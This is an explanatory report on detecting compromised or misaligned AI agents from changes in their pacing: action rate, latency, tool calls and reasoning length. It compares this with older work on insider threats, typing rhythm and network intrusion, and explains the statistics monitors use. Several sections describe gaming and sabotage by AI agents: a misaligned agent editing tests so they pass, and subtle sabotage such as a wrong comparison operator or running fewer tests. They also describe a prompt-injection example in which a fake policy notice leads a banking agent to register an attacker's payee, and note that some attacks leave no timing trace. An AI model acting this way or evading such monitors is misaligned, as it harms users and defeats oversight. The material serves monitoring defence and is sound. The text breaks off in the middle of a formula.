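# Changes in an AI agent's pacing as a warning sign of compromise or goal change

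## What is an AI agent's pacing, and why might a compromise change it?

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a multi-step task using software tools such as a web browser, a command line, an email account or a payment service. Once the user sets the task, the agent works on it for seconds or hours, often without asking for approval. Its pacing is the timing and volume of that activity. Pacing has four components: the action rate (actions per unit of time), the step latency (how long one round of work lasts), the tool-call frequency, and the deliberation length (how many reasoning tokens, or fragments of text, the model produces before it acts or answers).

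Security teams are interested in pacing because an agent can go wrong even when each of its actions looks normal. An outsider can hide instructions in a web page that turn an agent against its user, or a model can come out of training with a goal nobody intended. In either case, the agent may take a different amount of time because it is doing something other than its assigned job. Timing is also easy to record, and an analyst can study it without reading private content such as email. But many harmless things also change an agent's pace, and identifying them requires knowing how the agent spends its time.

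### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle at the centre of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software combines the user's request with standing instructions into one text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model generates its output token by token, producing either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. If the output is a tool request, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer. A single user message can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

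One pass around this loop is a step, which consists of one call to the model and any tool calls that result. Deliberation length is the number of tokens the model generates between receiving the prompt and requesting a tool. Step latency is the time from when the software sends the prompt until the last tool result comes back. The action rate is calculated from the times when the agent sends tool calls. The inter-action interval is the time between one action and the next, which is roughly one step latency when each step contains a single call. Tool-call frequency is the number of calls per step or per user request, so it requires no timing data.

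*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 sessions that 43 developers had run with the coding agents Codex and Claude Code. The agents averaged 1.2 tool calls per step and 10.8 per user request, but the median request took two tool calls, and one request in a hundred took 113 or more. The median step had 4.9 seconds of model generation and 0.1 seconds of tool time. Mean tool time per step was much higher, at 16.8 seconds, because a few calls ran for minutes or hours. The researchers describe all of this as normal work, so a coding agent's pace can vary widely even when nothing has gone wrong.

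The pacing signals an operator can see depend on which logs they have. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, built a detector that uses tool calls logged at a gateway, a server between the agent and its tools, without access to the agent's prompts or reasoning. An operator with these logs can count and time the calls but cannot tell how much of the gap between two calls went into reasoning. That requires the token counts returned with each model call, and providers differ in what they disclose. Zhu and colleagues found that Codex logs list reasoning tokens separately, while Claude Code logs list only total output. Both products encrypt the reasoning text, so an outside operator can learn at most its length from these logs. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* offer a shared format for recording agent activity, though the project has not yet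 marked them as stable.

### Where the time in a step goes

Step latency is the easiest of the four signals to collect and the hardest to interpret, because it adds together things that have nothing to do with one another:

step latency = queueing + input processing + (output tokens ÷ generation speed) + tool time

Engineers working on the efficiency of these systems use much the same sum. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) splits a model request into queueing, reading the input and generating each token in turn. *Multi-Objective Scheduling of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Workflows in Cloud Computing* (2026) adds, for each tool, the time per call multiplied by the number of calls.

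Queueing is the wait for a free place on the provider's servers, and it depends on other customers. In the queueing formula that *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* uses, the response time equals the working time divided by one minus the share of capacity in use. A half-busy server therefore takes twice as long to respond as an idle one, and a server at 90% of capacity takes ten times as long. Measurements in *JS$^2$* (2026) broadly agree, showing that the main source of delay moves from generation to queueing as more requests arrive at once.

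Processing the input usually takes a small share of model time because the model reads its whole prompt in one parallel pass. In the tests of *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), this share was between 1.4% and 9.0%. Generation took the rest, since a model must write its tokens one after another. *Held While Waiting* (Sreenivasa, 2026) analyzed 3,549 steps of customer-service agents running on a commercial model. Each extra output token added 19.3 to 19.5 milliseconds, a rate of about 52 tokens per second, on top of a fixed delay of roughly one second. A longer prompt added no measurable time.

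That last result held for prompts of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, but coding agents' prompts can be much longer. In the Codex sessions that Zhu and colleagues studied, the median generation speed fell from about 74 tokens per second with 12,000 tokens of input to about 55 with 185,000, and the estimated wait for the first token rose from 1.5 to 2.9 seconds. Every tool result adds to the prompt, so an agent can slow down simply because its session is long.

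The time an agent spends on tool calls depends on the tool. In *SPORK* (2026), tool calls took up 16% of the total time for an agent querying company databases and 37% for one browsing the web. The web agent's median tool call took 1.19 seconds, but one call in twenty took 70 seconds or more.

Suppose an agent's step spends half a second in a queue, one second processing input, 25 seconds generating 2,000 tokens of reasoning at 80 tokens per second, and three seconds running a tool, for a total of 29.5 seconds. The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time.

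| Situation | Reasoning tokens | Tokens per second | Generation time | Step latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2,000 | 80 | 25 s | 29.5 s |
| Agent reasons a quarter as much | 500 | 80 | 6.25 s | 10.75 s |
| Provider's speed halves | 2,000 | 40 | 50 s | 54.5 s |
| Agent reasons twice as much | 4,000 | 80 | 50 s | 54.5 s |

The last two rows show the same latency, but in one the agent has begun to deliberate twice as long, which might be worth investigating, while in the other the data centre is busy. Measuring latency more carefully cannot distinguish these cases.

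Provider speeds vary too much to ignore. Bian, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?*, sent the same question to several commercial services once an hour for five days, with the length of the answer held fixed. One model, Llama-3.1-405B, took between 6.5 and 449.9 seconds to answer, a 69-fold difference with no agent involved. Some services were much steadier (Gemini 1.5 Pro varied by only about 4%), and infrastructure has changed since the summer of 2025. Still, a model's speed depends on who is serving it. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, estimated that spreading requests for one open model across several providers would raise average generation speed by about 90% over its developer's own service. Speed can also depend on a setting. Anthropic's fast mode offers up to 2.5 times the output speed from the same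 model, with no change in its capabilities, according to the *Fast mode* documentation. In the example above, that setting alone would cut the step from 29.5 seconds to 14.5.

Logging tokens as well as seconds can show whether a change in pacing came from the server or the agent, because a slow server increases the time but leaves the token count at 2,000. This helps less on steps with little output. The median step in the sessions of Zhu and colleagues produced only 214 output tokens, which takes under three seconds to generate at 80 tokens per second. Ordinary variation in tool time would hide any change in so short a period.

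Even a real change in how long an agent deliberates may have an ordinary cause. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company lowered the product's default reasoning effort from high to medium on 4 March 2026, because long delays were making the program look frozen, and reversed the change on 7 April. Later in March it shipped a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions, and users saw repetition and odd tool choices. Anyone monitoring those agents could have seen their pace change without an attack or a new goal. An ordinary failure can also change an agent's pace. In a test in *AgentSight* (2025), a research agent called a search tool with the wrong arguments, received an error and kept repeating the same call until the monitor flagged its unusual resource use.

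### Hijacked, misaligned and sabotaging agents

A hijacked agent follows an outsider's instructions. A misaligned agent pursues a goal that its developers and users did not intend, with no outsider involved. A sabotaging agent is a misaligned agent that deliberately damages its assigned work while appearing to do it. There is a different reason to expect a change of pace in each case, and the expected changes are not all in the same direction.

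Hijacking usually begins with text. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) attributes this to the common practice of designing agent software to feed tool results back to the model as if they were authoritative, although they are the least trustworthy thing it reads. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) gives a synthetic banking example in which a user asks an agent to apply for a $10,000 loan and check the fees. The agent looks up the credit score, then the account balance, then the fees. The fee lookup returns a fake policy notice telling the agent to send the customer's details to an outside address for "verification". The agent's fourth action is to register that address as a payment beneficiary.

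The simplest argument for watching an agent's pace is that a compromise can give the agent extra work. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) observe in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* that a hijacked agent has to act through its tools, so carrying out an attacker's task on top of the user's takes more calls and more tokens. The extra work is easier to see in a short session. One added call increases activity by a third in a three-step banking task but is hard to notice in a coding request with a hundred calls. A compromise doesn't always increase activity, because some of the attacks that Abbasi and colleagues consider aim only to stop the agent from finishing its task, which could just as easily cut a session short.

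A hijacker may also take over the agent's account or connect a different model to it. The pacing is then likely to change even if the amount of work stays the same, because a person at a keyboard, a script and another company's model each work at a different tempo. Matching the agent's original tempo would take some effort.

However, a compromise need not change an agent's pacing. In what Pinjari and Saint-Germain call parameter manipulation, the agent calls the correct tool with corrupted arguments. Suppose the user wants to pay an invoice and the planted text changes the account number. The agent still makes one transfer, with about the same number of tokens and the same wait for the bank, so the timing record looks normal even though the money went to the wrong account.

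People usually expect a misaligned agent to take shortcuts. If an agent is told to make a failing program pass its tests, and its only goal is the test result, it can edit the tests. This may take far fewer steps and much less thought than finding the fault, so the warning sign would be finishing suspiciously early. But an unintended goal can also add work, if the agent starts to gather access or data that its task does not require. Many other unintended goals would not change how long the work takes. For example, an agent that has come to favour one supplier over another makes the same comparisons and places the same number of orders.

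Misalignment may also produce no detectable change in pace. A monitor compares the agent with its baseline, the range of behaviour recorded while it was believed to be working normally. If the agent has had the wrong goal since deployment, the baseline already includes the misbehaviour. Chu describes a gradual form of misalignment, in which deviation accumulates from biased surroundings without any triggering event and shows up only in comparisons across hundreds of sessions. A hijack is easier to detect in this respect because the agent's behaviour before it reads the planted text can normally be compared with its behaviour afterward.

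An agent that sabotages its work has to do the work well enough to pass, find a place for the damage, and keep reviewers from noticing. This should take more reasoning than doing the work alone, a prediction researchers can test by counting tokens. The prediction is weakest for simple sabotage. For example, an agent writing a check on withdrawal limits could type "greater than" where the rule needs "greater than or equal to". The flawed line takes as long to write as the correct one and requires the same tool call to save. An agent could also sabotage a project by doing less, such as running one test when it should have run ten, which would speed it up.

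In all of these cases, the pace changes only if the harmful behaviour takes a different amount of time or text from the behaviour it replaces, regardless of how much harm it does. A clumsy hijack that achieves nothing may produce a burst of calls, while substituting a single account number produces no change in pace. On this reasoning alone, I would expect pacing monitors to work best against attackers who have a lot of work to get through.

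### Scoring a detector

Detectors of compromised agents analyze the trace, which is the recorded sequence of an agent's tool calls with their arguments and results. A pacing monitor is a content-blind detector, meaning it uses counts, lengths, times or tool names but not the meaning of the text. It gives each session a score and flags sessions that score above a threshold.

Suppose such a monitor checks 1,000 sessions, of which 100 are compromised, and flags 80 compromised sessions and 90 normal ones. Its recall, the share of compromised sessions that it flags, is 80%. Its false-positive rate, the share of normal sessions that it flags, is 90 out of 900, or 10%. Its precision, the share of flagged sessions that are compromised, is 80 out of 170, or 47%. The prevalence, the share of all sessions that are compromised, is 10%.

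All of those except prevalence depend on where the operator sets the threshold. Researchers often report the AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random compromised session above a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its weakness, as Abbasi and colleagues point out, is that it stays the same as compromise gets rarer, while precision falls.

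## What has timing revealed about human insiders and network intruders?

Security researchers were timing people and programs decades before AI agents existed. In *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987), Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist then at SRI International, proposed detecting break-ins by comparing a computer's activity logs with a profile of what each user and program normally does. Denning's profiles used three kinds of measure. An event counter records how many times something happens in a period, such as failed passwords per minute. An interval timer records the time between two related events, such as one login and the next. A resource measure records how much of something an action uses, such as processor time. Pacing signals apply the same measures to an agent. The action rate is an event counter, the inter-action interval is an interval timer, and the deliberation length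 is a resource measure.

Denning expected different intruders to disturb different measures. Someone guessing passwords would cause a burst of failed logins, an employee leaking documents might log in at unusual times, and a Trojan horse (a program with a hidden malicious function) might use a different amount of processor time from the genuine version. The model included several statistical tests but no measured detection rates. Later systems built profiles from typing rate, login location, command counts and resource use, but no one compared them rigorously for years.

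### Masqueraders at the command line

A masquerader is a person who uses somebody else's account. To test ways of detecting masqueraders, Schonlau, DuMouchel and colleagues (*Computer Intrusion*, 2001) logged the first 15,000 commands that each of about 70 people ran on Unix computers. They picked 50 people as victims and inserted stretches of the other 20 people's commands into the victims' records. They left each victim's first 5,000 commands unaltered so that a detector could learn that person's profile. The detector then judged the remaining commands in blocks of 100. About 5% of these blocks came from an intruder, and the people running the detectors did not know which ones.

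The study used real commands and simulated intrusions. The logs also contained start times, end times and processor seconds, but the researchers used only the command names and users. Their results, converted here to recall per block, therefore show how well a detector can do without timing data.

| Method | What it compares with the user's past | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | Use of rare commands | 1.4% | 39.4% |
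| Bayes one-step Markov | Which command follows which | 6.7% | 69.3% |
| Hybrid multistep Markov | Longer sequences of commands | 3.2% | 49.3% |
| Compression | How well old and new commands compress together | 5.0% | 34.2% |
| Sequence-Match | Runs of ten commands | 3.7% | 36.8% |
| IPAM | How often the next command is predictable | 2.7% | 41.1% |

The first four methods were meant to have a false-positive rate of 1%, but all exceeded it. When the researchers reset the thresholds to give exactly 1%, even the best methods missed about 70% of the intruders' blocks. False alarms tended to come in long runs, perhaps because a user had started new work.

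The action rate alone could have separated some victims from some intruders, because some people took a few days to run 15,000 commands and others took months. Schonlau and colleagues suggested combining their methods with other evidence, including keystroke timing, but the experiment cannot show how much that would have helped.

Researchers also dispute whether the experiment tested intrusion at all. Its "intruders" were ordinary people doing their ordinary work. Schonlau and colleagues considered this a worst case, since a real intruder would probably do something stranger. *Masquerade Attack Detection Using a Search Behavior Modeling Approach* describes much of this earlier work as author identification, because the detector only has to tell one innocent person from another. That paper used new recordings of normal and masquerade sessions on Windows computers. Its detector tracked how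 people search, on the theory that a stranger has to look around more than the owner does, and it caught every masquerader at a false-positive rate of 1.4%. An operator must work out which commands and applications are for searching before counting searches, so even this result depended on context as well as volume.

### Insiders in invented companies

A malicious insider is harder to spot than a masquerader because the account, the habits and the baseline all belong to the same person. Companies rarely release logs of their employees' activity, so most researchers have used the CERT datasets from Carnegie Mellon University, according to *Deep Learning for Insider Threat Detection* (2020). These are the computer records of a fictional company. According to *Anomaly Detection for Scenario-based Insider Activities using CGAN Augmented Data* (2021), the commonly used version, r4.2, covers 1,000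 employees over 500 days and includes 70 malicious insiders. After processing, about 0.3% of its records were malicious (966, compared with 330,452 normal ones).

Timing and volume are central to the scenarios. In one, an employee who has never worked late or used a removable drive starts logging in after hours, plugging in a drive and uploading company data. In another, an employee about to leave for a competitor copies files to a thumb drive much more often than before. A detector that counts late logins and drive connections should do well on such data, but good results would be weaker evidence than they seem.

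Glasser and Lindauer explained in *Bridging the Gap* (2013) that they generated the data without comparable real logs, so their settings for how people behave were "largely ad hoc". In one scenario, layoffs leave an employee angry, and the software then makes that employee less punctual. A detector that flags the change in login times is therefore detecting a rule that the designers wrote. Glasser and Lindauer acknowledged that the data can be used to test whether a system finds the 0.1% of users who plug in USB drives most often, but not whether those users are more likely to be malicious.

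Simple thresholds produce many false alarms even on this tidy data. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) tested rules and thresholds on r4.2 and got 79.72 false alarms a day. A version that correlated evidence from different logs before raising an alarm got 6.32. (The paper wrongly calls CERT a real enterprise dataset.) The data has 70 insiders in 500 days, or about one a week, so the better system would still raise roughly 45 false alarms for each insider.

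Help Net Security's *Why a new AI tool could change how we test insider threat* (2025) reports that detectors trained on datasets such as CERT often fail in live networks. It describes a system called Chimera, in which AI agents play the employees to produce more varied logs. CERT is also dated, since it contains no chat threads, issue tickets or pull requests, as *OrgForge-IT* (2026) points out. In *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data*, Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues inserted fictional insiders into the records of real users, which makes the false alarms realistic, though the attacks are still invented.

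Commercial products in this area are called user and entity behaviour analytics. They keep a baseline for each person and each "entity", such as a server or an automated account, and score departures from it. Many of the usual measures are counts, such as logins, downloads or megabytes sent. Google took a different approach with Facade, the system it has used against insider threats since 2018. In *Facade*, Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2024) argue that measuring volume exposes only flagrant thefts, after they have happened, and misses an employee who takes a single valuable chip design. Facade scores each access on its own, based on how likely someone with that employee's role, projects and colleagues would be to open that document or database table.

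To test Facade, 15 Google employees searched for secrets outside their own areas amid the company's real activity. Limited to ten investigations a day in a company with more than 100,000 employees, the system found three or four of the 15. The most suspicious single access was detectable at a false-positive rate below 0.0003%. Google needs rates this low because almost all activity is innocent, a problem Stefan Axelsson described in his work on base rates.

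This is the most realistic of the insider tests, and it favours context over volume, but it didn't compare them directly. Kantchelian and colleagues had no other system to compare with Facade, and they had told the volunteers not to take any data out of the company, which left little for a detector of bulk copying to find. Their case against volume therefore rests on which thefts matter most, and it seems a good one for a company whose secrets can fit in one file.

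### Typing rhythm

Keystroke dynamics is the attempt to recognize people by how long they hold each key and how long they take to reach the next one. It isolates timing better than any other test in this field, because researchers can have everyone type the same text, so that any difference a detector finds must come from rhythm.

In a 2009 benchmark, *Keystroke Dynamics*, Killourhy and Maxion had 51 people type the password ".tie5Roanl" 400 times each, over eight sessions on different days. They treated each person in turn as the password's owner, training 14 detectors on the owner's first 200 repetitions and testing them on the owner's other 200 and on samples from the other 50 people. The usual measure is the equal-error rate, the error rate at the threshold where a detector rejects the owner as often as it accepts an impostor. The best detector averaged 9.6%, which is far better than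 chance, but rejecting the owner about one time in ten would soon annoy users.

Average error rates conceal wide variation. *A Scientific Understanding of Keystroke Dynamics* (Killourhy, 2012) found that the best classifier's error rate ranged from 0% to 63% depending on the user, and that impostors who could touch-type were three times as likely to escape detection. One neural network had a false-positive rate of 1% in its original evaluation but 86% when Killourhy and Maxion rebuilt and retested it, although both teams set the threshold so that no impostor got through. Killourhy concluded that a classifier has no single error rate, because the rate depends on who is typing, what they type and how the researcher measures it.

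A person's typing rhythm also drifts over time. Parkinson, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics*, used data from 85 people who typed 40 passwords every week for eight weeks. The equal-error rates of four detectors ranged from 14.6% to 27.2% when the baseline and the test came from the same week, and from 25.5% to 37.1% when they were seven weeks apart. Error rates rose by about 1.7 percentage points a week, and the detectors' ranking stayed the same, so even the best detector still needed its baseline renewed.

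Those experiments all concern short, fixed passwords. Continuous authentication would check people throughout the day, whatever they typed. *Fast Free-text Authentication via Instance-based Keystroke Dynamics* (2020) describes this as difficult because people do so many different things at a keyboard. *TypeNet* (2020) addressed the problem with a neural network trained on 55 million keystrokes from 68,000 people and tested on up to 100,000 others, and reported competitive accuracy. A network of the same general design was the least accurate of the four that Parkinson and colleagues tried on passwords, although they had not tuned it for the task.

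Timing alone worked here on real typing, but only moderately well and only for identifying who was typing. The impostors were other volunteers, and the detector could not tell whether the rightful owner was doing something wrong.

### Floods, scans and regular calls home

Some of the clearest successes in using timing came from network monitoring, because certain attacks cannot work without a lot of traffic. A machine scanning for weak points has to contact many others, and one flooding a website has to send it many requests. The dataset for the 1999 KDD Cup, a data-mining contest, helped make counts over short windows a standard feature. For each connection, it includes the number of other connections to the same machine in the previous two seconds. The traffic came from a simulated US Air Force network.

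The contest results suggest that such counts are more useful for detecting floods and scans than remote break-ins, although they were only one group among 41 features. The winning entry correctly classified 97% of the records from flooding attacks and 83% of those from scans, but only 8% of those from attempts to gain access from a remote machine, many of which need only one connection. Some scanners in the data also went slowly, trying perhaps one machine a minute, so nothing unusual appeared in any two-second window. To catch these, the dataset's designers added counts over the last 100 connections, however long those took, since slowing down does not reduce the number of connections an attacker has to make.

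Regular timing can also give intruders away. Malware that has infected a computer usually contacts the attacker's server from time to time for instructions. In *Detection of Early-Stage Enterprise Infection by Mining Large-Scale Log Data*, Oprea, Li and colleagues (2014) examined 43 samples of such malware from one well-known hacking group and found that 39 made contact at nearly constant intervals, while the other four randomized the timing.

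*Network Security Modeling using NetFlow Data* (2021) computes the average and standard deviation of the gaps between successive connections. A low standard deviation suggests that a program is connecting on a timer. Gaps of 600, 602, 599 and 601 seconds have an average of 600.5 and a standard deviation of about one second. Someone browsing the web might leave gaps of 5, 240, 12 and 2,145 seconds, which have the same average but a standard deviation of about 900.

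Plenty of harmless programs also run on timers, to check for email or software updates, so Oprea and colleagues began with websites that the company's computers had never contacted before and that only a few of them were now contacting. A network of more than 100,000 machines still produced about 50,000 of these a day. Their detector then combined the timing of the connections with details such as how recently the site's name was registered, and looked for other sites that the same computers had visited. In a month of real logs it flagged 375 sites, of which analysts confirmed 289, or 77%, as malicious or suspicious. Ninety-eight of those were new to both the company and VirusTotal, a service that pools the results of many antivirus programs. On a second set of real logs, into which experts at Los Alamos National Laboratory had inserted 20 simulated attacks, about 98% of its detections were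 correct. Regular timing helped to pick out candidates, but only when combined with information about where the connections went.

### From people to agents

Much of this evidence depends on facts about people that are not true of agents. Kantchelian and colleagues state that Facade does not apply to AI agents, because it characterizes people by their meetings, code reviews and managers. Nobody has yet settled on the equivalents for an agent. Counts and intervals are easier to transfer, since anything with a log has an action rate, but they may mean something different for an agent.

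The time of day loses most of its value as a warning sign when applied to agents. A login at 3 a.m. is suspicious because the employee is normally asleep, whereas an agent runs whenever a schedule, another program or a user in a different time zone starts it. Activity that nobody requested would still be a bad sign, but an operator can find it only by matching the agent's actions to its requests. Regular intervals are also less useful. Network defenders look for evenly spaced connections because people don't browse that way, but an agent that checks every ten minutes whether a long job has finished will produce the same pattern. A connection to an unfamiliar destination should be as informative for agents as it was for infected computers.

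Human masqueraders gave themselves away by searching through files that the owner knew well. A coding agent may begin a session with little or no memory of the last one, so it routinely lists folders and reads files to find its way. If a hijacked agent searched for passwords, those searches might be harder to notice because its normal activity already includes so many.

An agent's output slows as its prompt grows, much as people slow down when they get tired. But an operator can read the prompt's length from the log and allow for it, which an employer can't do with an employee's fatigue. Starting a new session also removes the slowdown immediately.

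A typist's rhythm drifts over weeks, while an agent's can change overnight because the provider has updated the model or the operator has edited the prompt. When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, weekly or monthly baselines would have been little use that day. It makes more sense to tie each baseline to a particular combination of model, prompt, tools and settings, and to record a new one when any of them changes. Recording a baseline is much easier for agents than for people. Killourhy and Maxion needed four sessions on separate days to collect 200 training samples from each typist, but an operator can run 200 copies of an agent on test tasks at the same time.

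The keystroke results also have limited application to agents, because they concern a change of person. The closest equivalent is a different model or operator taking over the same account, which the timing of the agent's output may reveal. An agent that obeys instructions planted in a web page is still the same model on the same servers, producing text at the same speed. It is more like an insider, whose account and habits stay the same while their purpose changes. The insider research is less encouraging than the keystroke research, since its best results came from context.

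Its main objection to volume applies equally to agents, because stealing one document takes one access, whoever does it. The problem with the CERT data also applies, because researchers who test monitors for agents often have to write the attacks themselves. If their attacks add ten tool calls, a detector that counts tool calls will catch them. In 2010, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson made a related complaint about the shortage of realistic test data for network intrusion detection.

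Parallel copies of an agent are a new problem because they can share one account. Suppose ten copies do so, and each performs six actions a minute. If a hijacker makes one copy work twice as fast, the account's total rises only from 60 actions a minute to 66. The log has to identify each copy's session, or the change will be hard to see in the total.

Comparing an agent's copies with one another can fail badly, even though they are far more alike than any two employees. Facade ignores a suspicious event if several people with similar colleagues do much the same thing at about the same time. The reasoning is that they probably share a business purpose, and that an attacker would find it much harder to compromise several people than one. Compromising several copies of an agent may be no harder than compromising one. If 20 copies read the same poisoned web page, all 20 may change pace together,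 and none will stand out. Only a comparison with their earlier baseline would show that anything had happened.

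## How does a monitor decide that an agent's pace has changed?

Setting up a pacing monitor involves logging the activity, grouping similar sessions, fitting a baseline to each group, scoring new activity against that baseline, and choosing the score that will raise an alarm. The statistical methods are mostly decades old and come from fields such as factory inspection and disease surveillance. They are hard to apply to agents because agents' normal activity is so uneven, and a test designed for steadier counts will flag ordinary busy hours as trouble.

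### Logging and grouping sessions

Each log entry needs the start and end times of a model call or tool call, the tool's name, the token counts, and labels for the session and the user's request. The monitor can calculate the pacing signals from these fields. It also needs a record of when the agent had work to do. If an agent has nothing to do between noon and one o'clock, counting that hour as zero calls would lower the baseline and make the next busy hour look suspicious.

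The operator then sorts the sessions by agent version and task type. In *Observability and monitoring*, Amazon Web Services advises customers to tag their logs with details such as version, region and user role. The version has to cover the software that runs the agent's loop, as well as the model, prompt, tools and settings. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool results raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent spent extra turns recovering what was missing. A monitor would have detected a change of pace, but the cause was a harmless attempt to save money.

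A baseline from the wrong version of an agent can be useless. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) describes a monitor that looks for failing agents using the text of each step, the tools called, errors and output length. Dubey fitted it to normal runs of one model, Qwen2.5 7B, and applied it to another, Llama 3.1 8B, on matching tasks. It raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs, and its AUROC was 0.527, barely better than chance. The AUROC rose to 0.885 when Dubey refitted the monitor to Llama's own runs. Dubey concluded that the baseline must come from the exact deployment, including the same tools and temperature (a setting that controls how random the model's output is). The final version left out latency because it depended on the machine.

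*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports the same problem with long conversations. A drift-detection rule tuned on GPT-4o-mini caught 6 of 18 drifting conversations on one other model and 1 of 18 on another. Neither study tested pacing alone, but models differ so much in pace that a pacing baseline is unlikely to transfer to other models any better.

A monitor should determine the task type from the user's request, not from what the agent goes on to do. If it sorted sessions by the tools they use, an agent that was supposed to summarize email but had started copying files would end up in the file-copying group, where its pace would look normal.

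Dividing sessions into finer groups makes comparisons fairer but leaves fewer sessions in each group. Dividing 1,000 sessions among four versions and five task types leaves an average of 50 per group, which is too few to show what a one-in-a-hundred session looks like.

### Allowing for the task

Raw token counts mean little without knowing the task. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran agents built on eight models through 500 software problems, four times each. The most expensive problem took about 7 million more tokens, on average, than the cheapest. Experts' difficulty ratings correlated only weakly with token totals (rank correlation 0.32), so an operator cannot rely on an engineer's judgment to predict how many tokens a task should take. Most of the tokens are input, so an operator who wants to measure deliberation has to count reasoning tokens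 separately.

The simplest correction is to divide each session's figure by the median for its task type. If the median is four tool calls for a refund request and 60 for a software change, a session with 40 calls is at ten times the median for the first task but only two-thirds of the median for the second. Reasoning length needs the same correction, because 3,000 tokens may be strange before a database lookup but are normal before a difficult proof.

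Calls per user request is a more reliable measure of pace than calls per step, because the agent doesn't control how many requests it receives. Calls per step is easy to compute from the log, but a hijacked agent can add steps as well as calls. If a request that normally takes 10 calls in 8 steps now takes 20 calls in 16, calls per step stays at 1.25, while calls per request doubles.

Normalising by task still leaves a lot of noise. Bai and colleagues found that when the same model attempted the same problem four times, the run with the most tokens used about twice as many as the run with the fewest on average, and up to 30 times as many in extreme cases. *TokenCast* (2026) reports a wide spread when GPT-5.4 repeated 48 tasks, so the problem persists in newer models. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026), the length of the agents' reasoning varied even more than their token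 use, and the paper warns that a difference of around 10% on a single task may be noise.

A single session that uses twice the usual number of tokens is weak evidence of anything. Averages are more informative, because the random error in the average of 25 independent sessions is a fifth of the error in one. But averaging helps only if the change affects many of those sessions, as a new model behind the account would. A single poisoned web page might affect only one.

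### Measuring gaps between actions

Intervals between actions pose a different problem, because a few long tool calls, like those in the sessions of Zhu and colleagues, can dominate the average. For example, an agent might leave gaps of 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 600 seconds, the last while it waits for a long test to finish. The mean is 72 seconds and the standard deviation is 198, so a monitor using those figures would not flag a doubling of every gap.

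The median, the middle value of the sorted gaps, is 6 seconds, and it would be the same if the test had taken 60 seconds or 6,000. A matching measure of spread is the median absolute deviation, which is the median of the gaps' distances from their median. Here it is 1 second. Multiplying it by 1.48 makes it comparable to a standard deviation for normally distributed data and gives about 1.5 seconds. If the typical gap rose to 12 seconds, it would be four of these units above the baseline.

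The measures of center and spread both need to be robust to outliers. An example in AWS's *Using CloudWatch anomaly detection* sets the upper limit for a measurement at the median plus three standard deviations. For these gaps, that formula would put the limit at about 600 seconds, because the long wait barely affects the median but inflates the standard deviation.

The median's weakness is that it filters out bursts along with long waits. If 20 of an agent's 200 gaps in a day shrink to a tenth of a second, the median hardly changes. A monitor can find bursts more easily by counting calls.

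### Testing one window at a time

A single-window test counts the actions in a fixed period and asks how far the count lies from the baseline. Suppose an agent normally makes 20 tool calls an hour. If calls occur independently at a constant average rate, the hourly counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The standard deviation is then the square root of 20, or about 4.5. The score for an hour with x calls, where λ0 is the baseline rate, is:

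z = (x − λ0) ÷ √λ0

For an hour with 35 calls, z = (35 − 20) ÷ 4.47, or about 3.4, so a monitor using the common alarm level of three standard deviations would flag that hour. An agent working around the clock would have an hour with 35 or more calls by chance about once in 670 hours, or roughly every four weeks.

But agents often make calls in bursts. An agent might open four files at a time, in groups that begin at random, five times an hour on average. It still averages 20 calls an hour, but the variance is 80, or four times the mean. This is called overdispersion, and *Control Charts for Poisson Counts based on the Stein-Chen Identity* (2023) describes it as the most common way in which counts depart from the Poisson assumption. The score needs an extra term, φ, which is the variance of the baseline counts divided by their mean:

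z = (x − λ0) ÷ √(φ × λ0)

With φ = 4, the standard deviation is 8.9 and the same 35 calls score only 1.7. An hour that busy would occur about once in 15 hours, or more than once a day. An operator who assumed a Poisson distribution would be investigating normal hours almost every day, and might conclude that the monitor was broken when the fault was in the assumption. A simulation in *Bayesian Superiority in On/Off analysis* (2026), a paper on detecting signals in physics, showed the same general effect, with tests derived for Poisson counts giving more false positives as overdispersion grew.

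Multiplying the Poisson variance by a constant, as above, is a standard correction, but it sets limits equally far above and below the mean. *Prediction intervals for overdispersed Poisson data* (2024) points out that real counts can be heavily skewed to the right, with occasional very high values and none below zero. A monitor can instead use the baseline's percentiles and flag any hour busier than 99.9% of past hours. This method makes no assumption about the distribution, but it needs well over 1,000 hours of data (more than six weeks) to estimate the limit.

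The correction also makes the monitor less sensitive. With Poisson counts, 34 calls in an hour would be more than three standard deviations above the mean. With φ = 4, it takes 47, so a bursty agent can more than double its activity for an hour without triggering an alarm. Shorter windows make sudden bursts easier to detect, since 15 calls in five minutes stand out far more against the usual one or two than in an hourly total.

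### Adding up small changes

A lasting increase from 20 to 30 calls an hour may never produce one extreme hour. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, looks for it by carrying evidence forward:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

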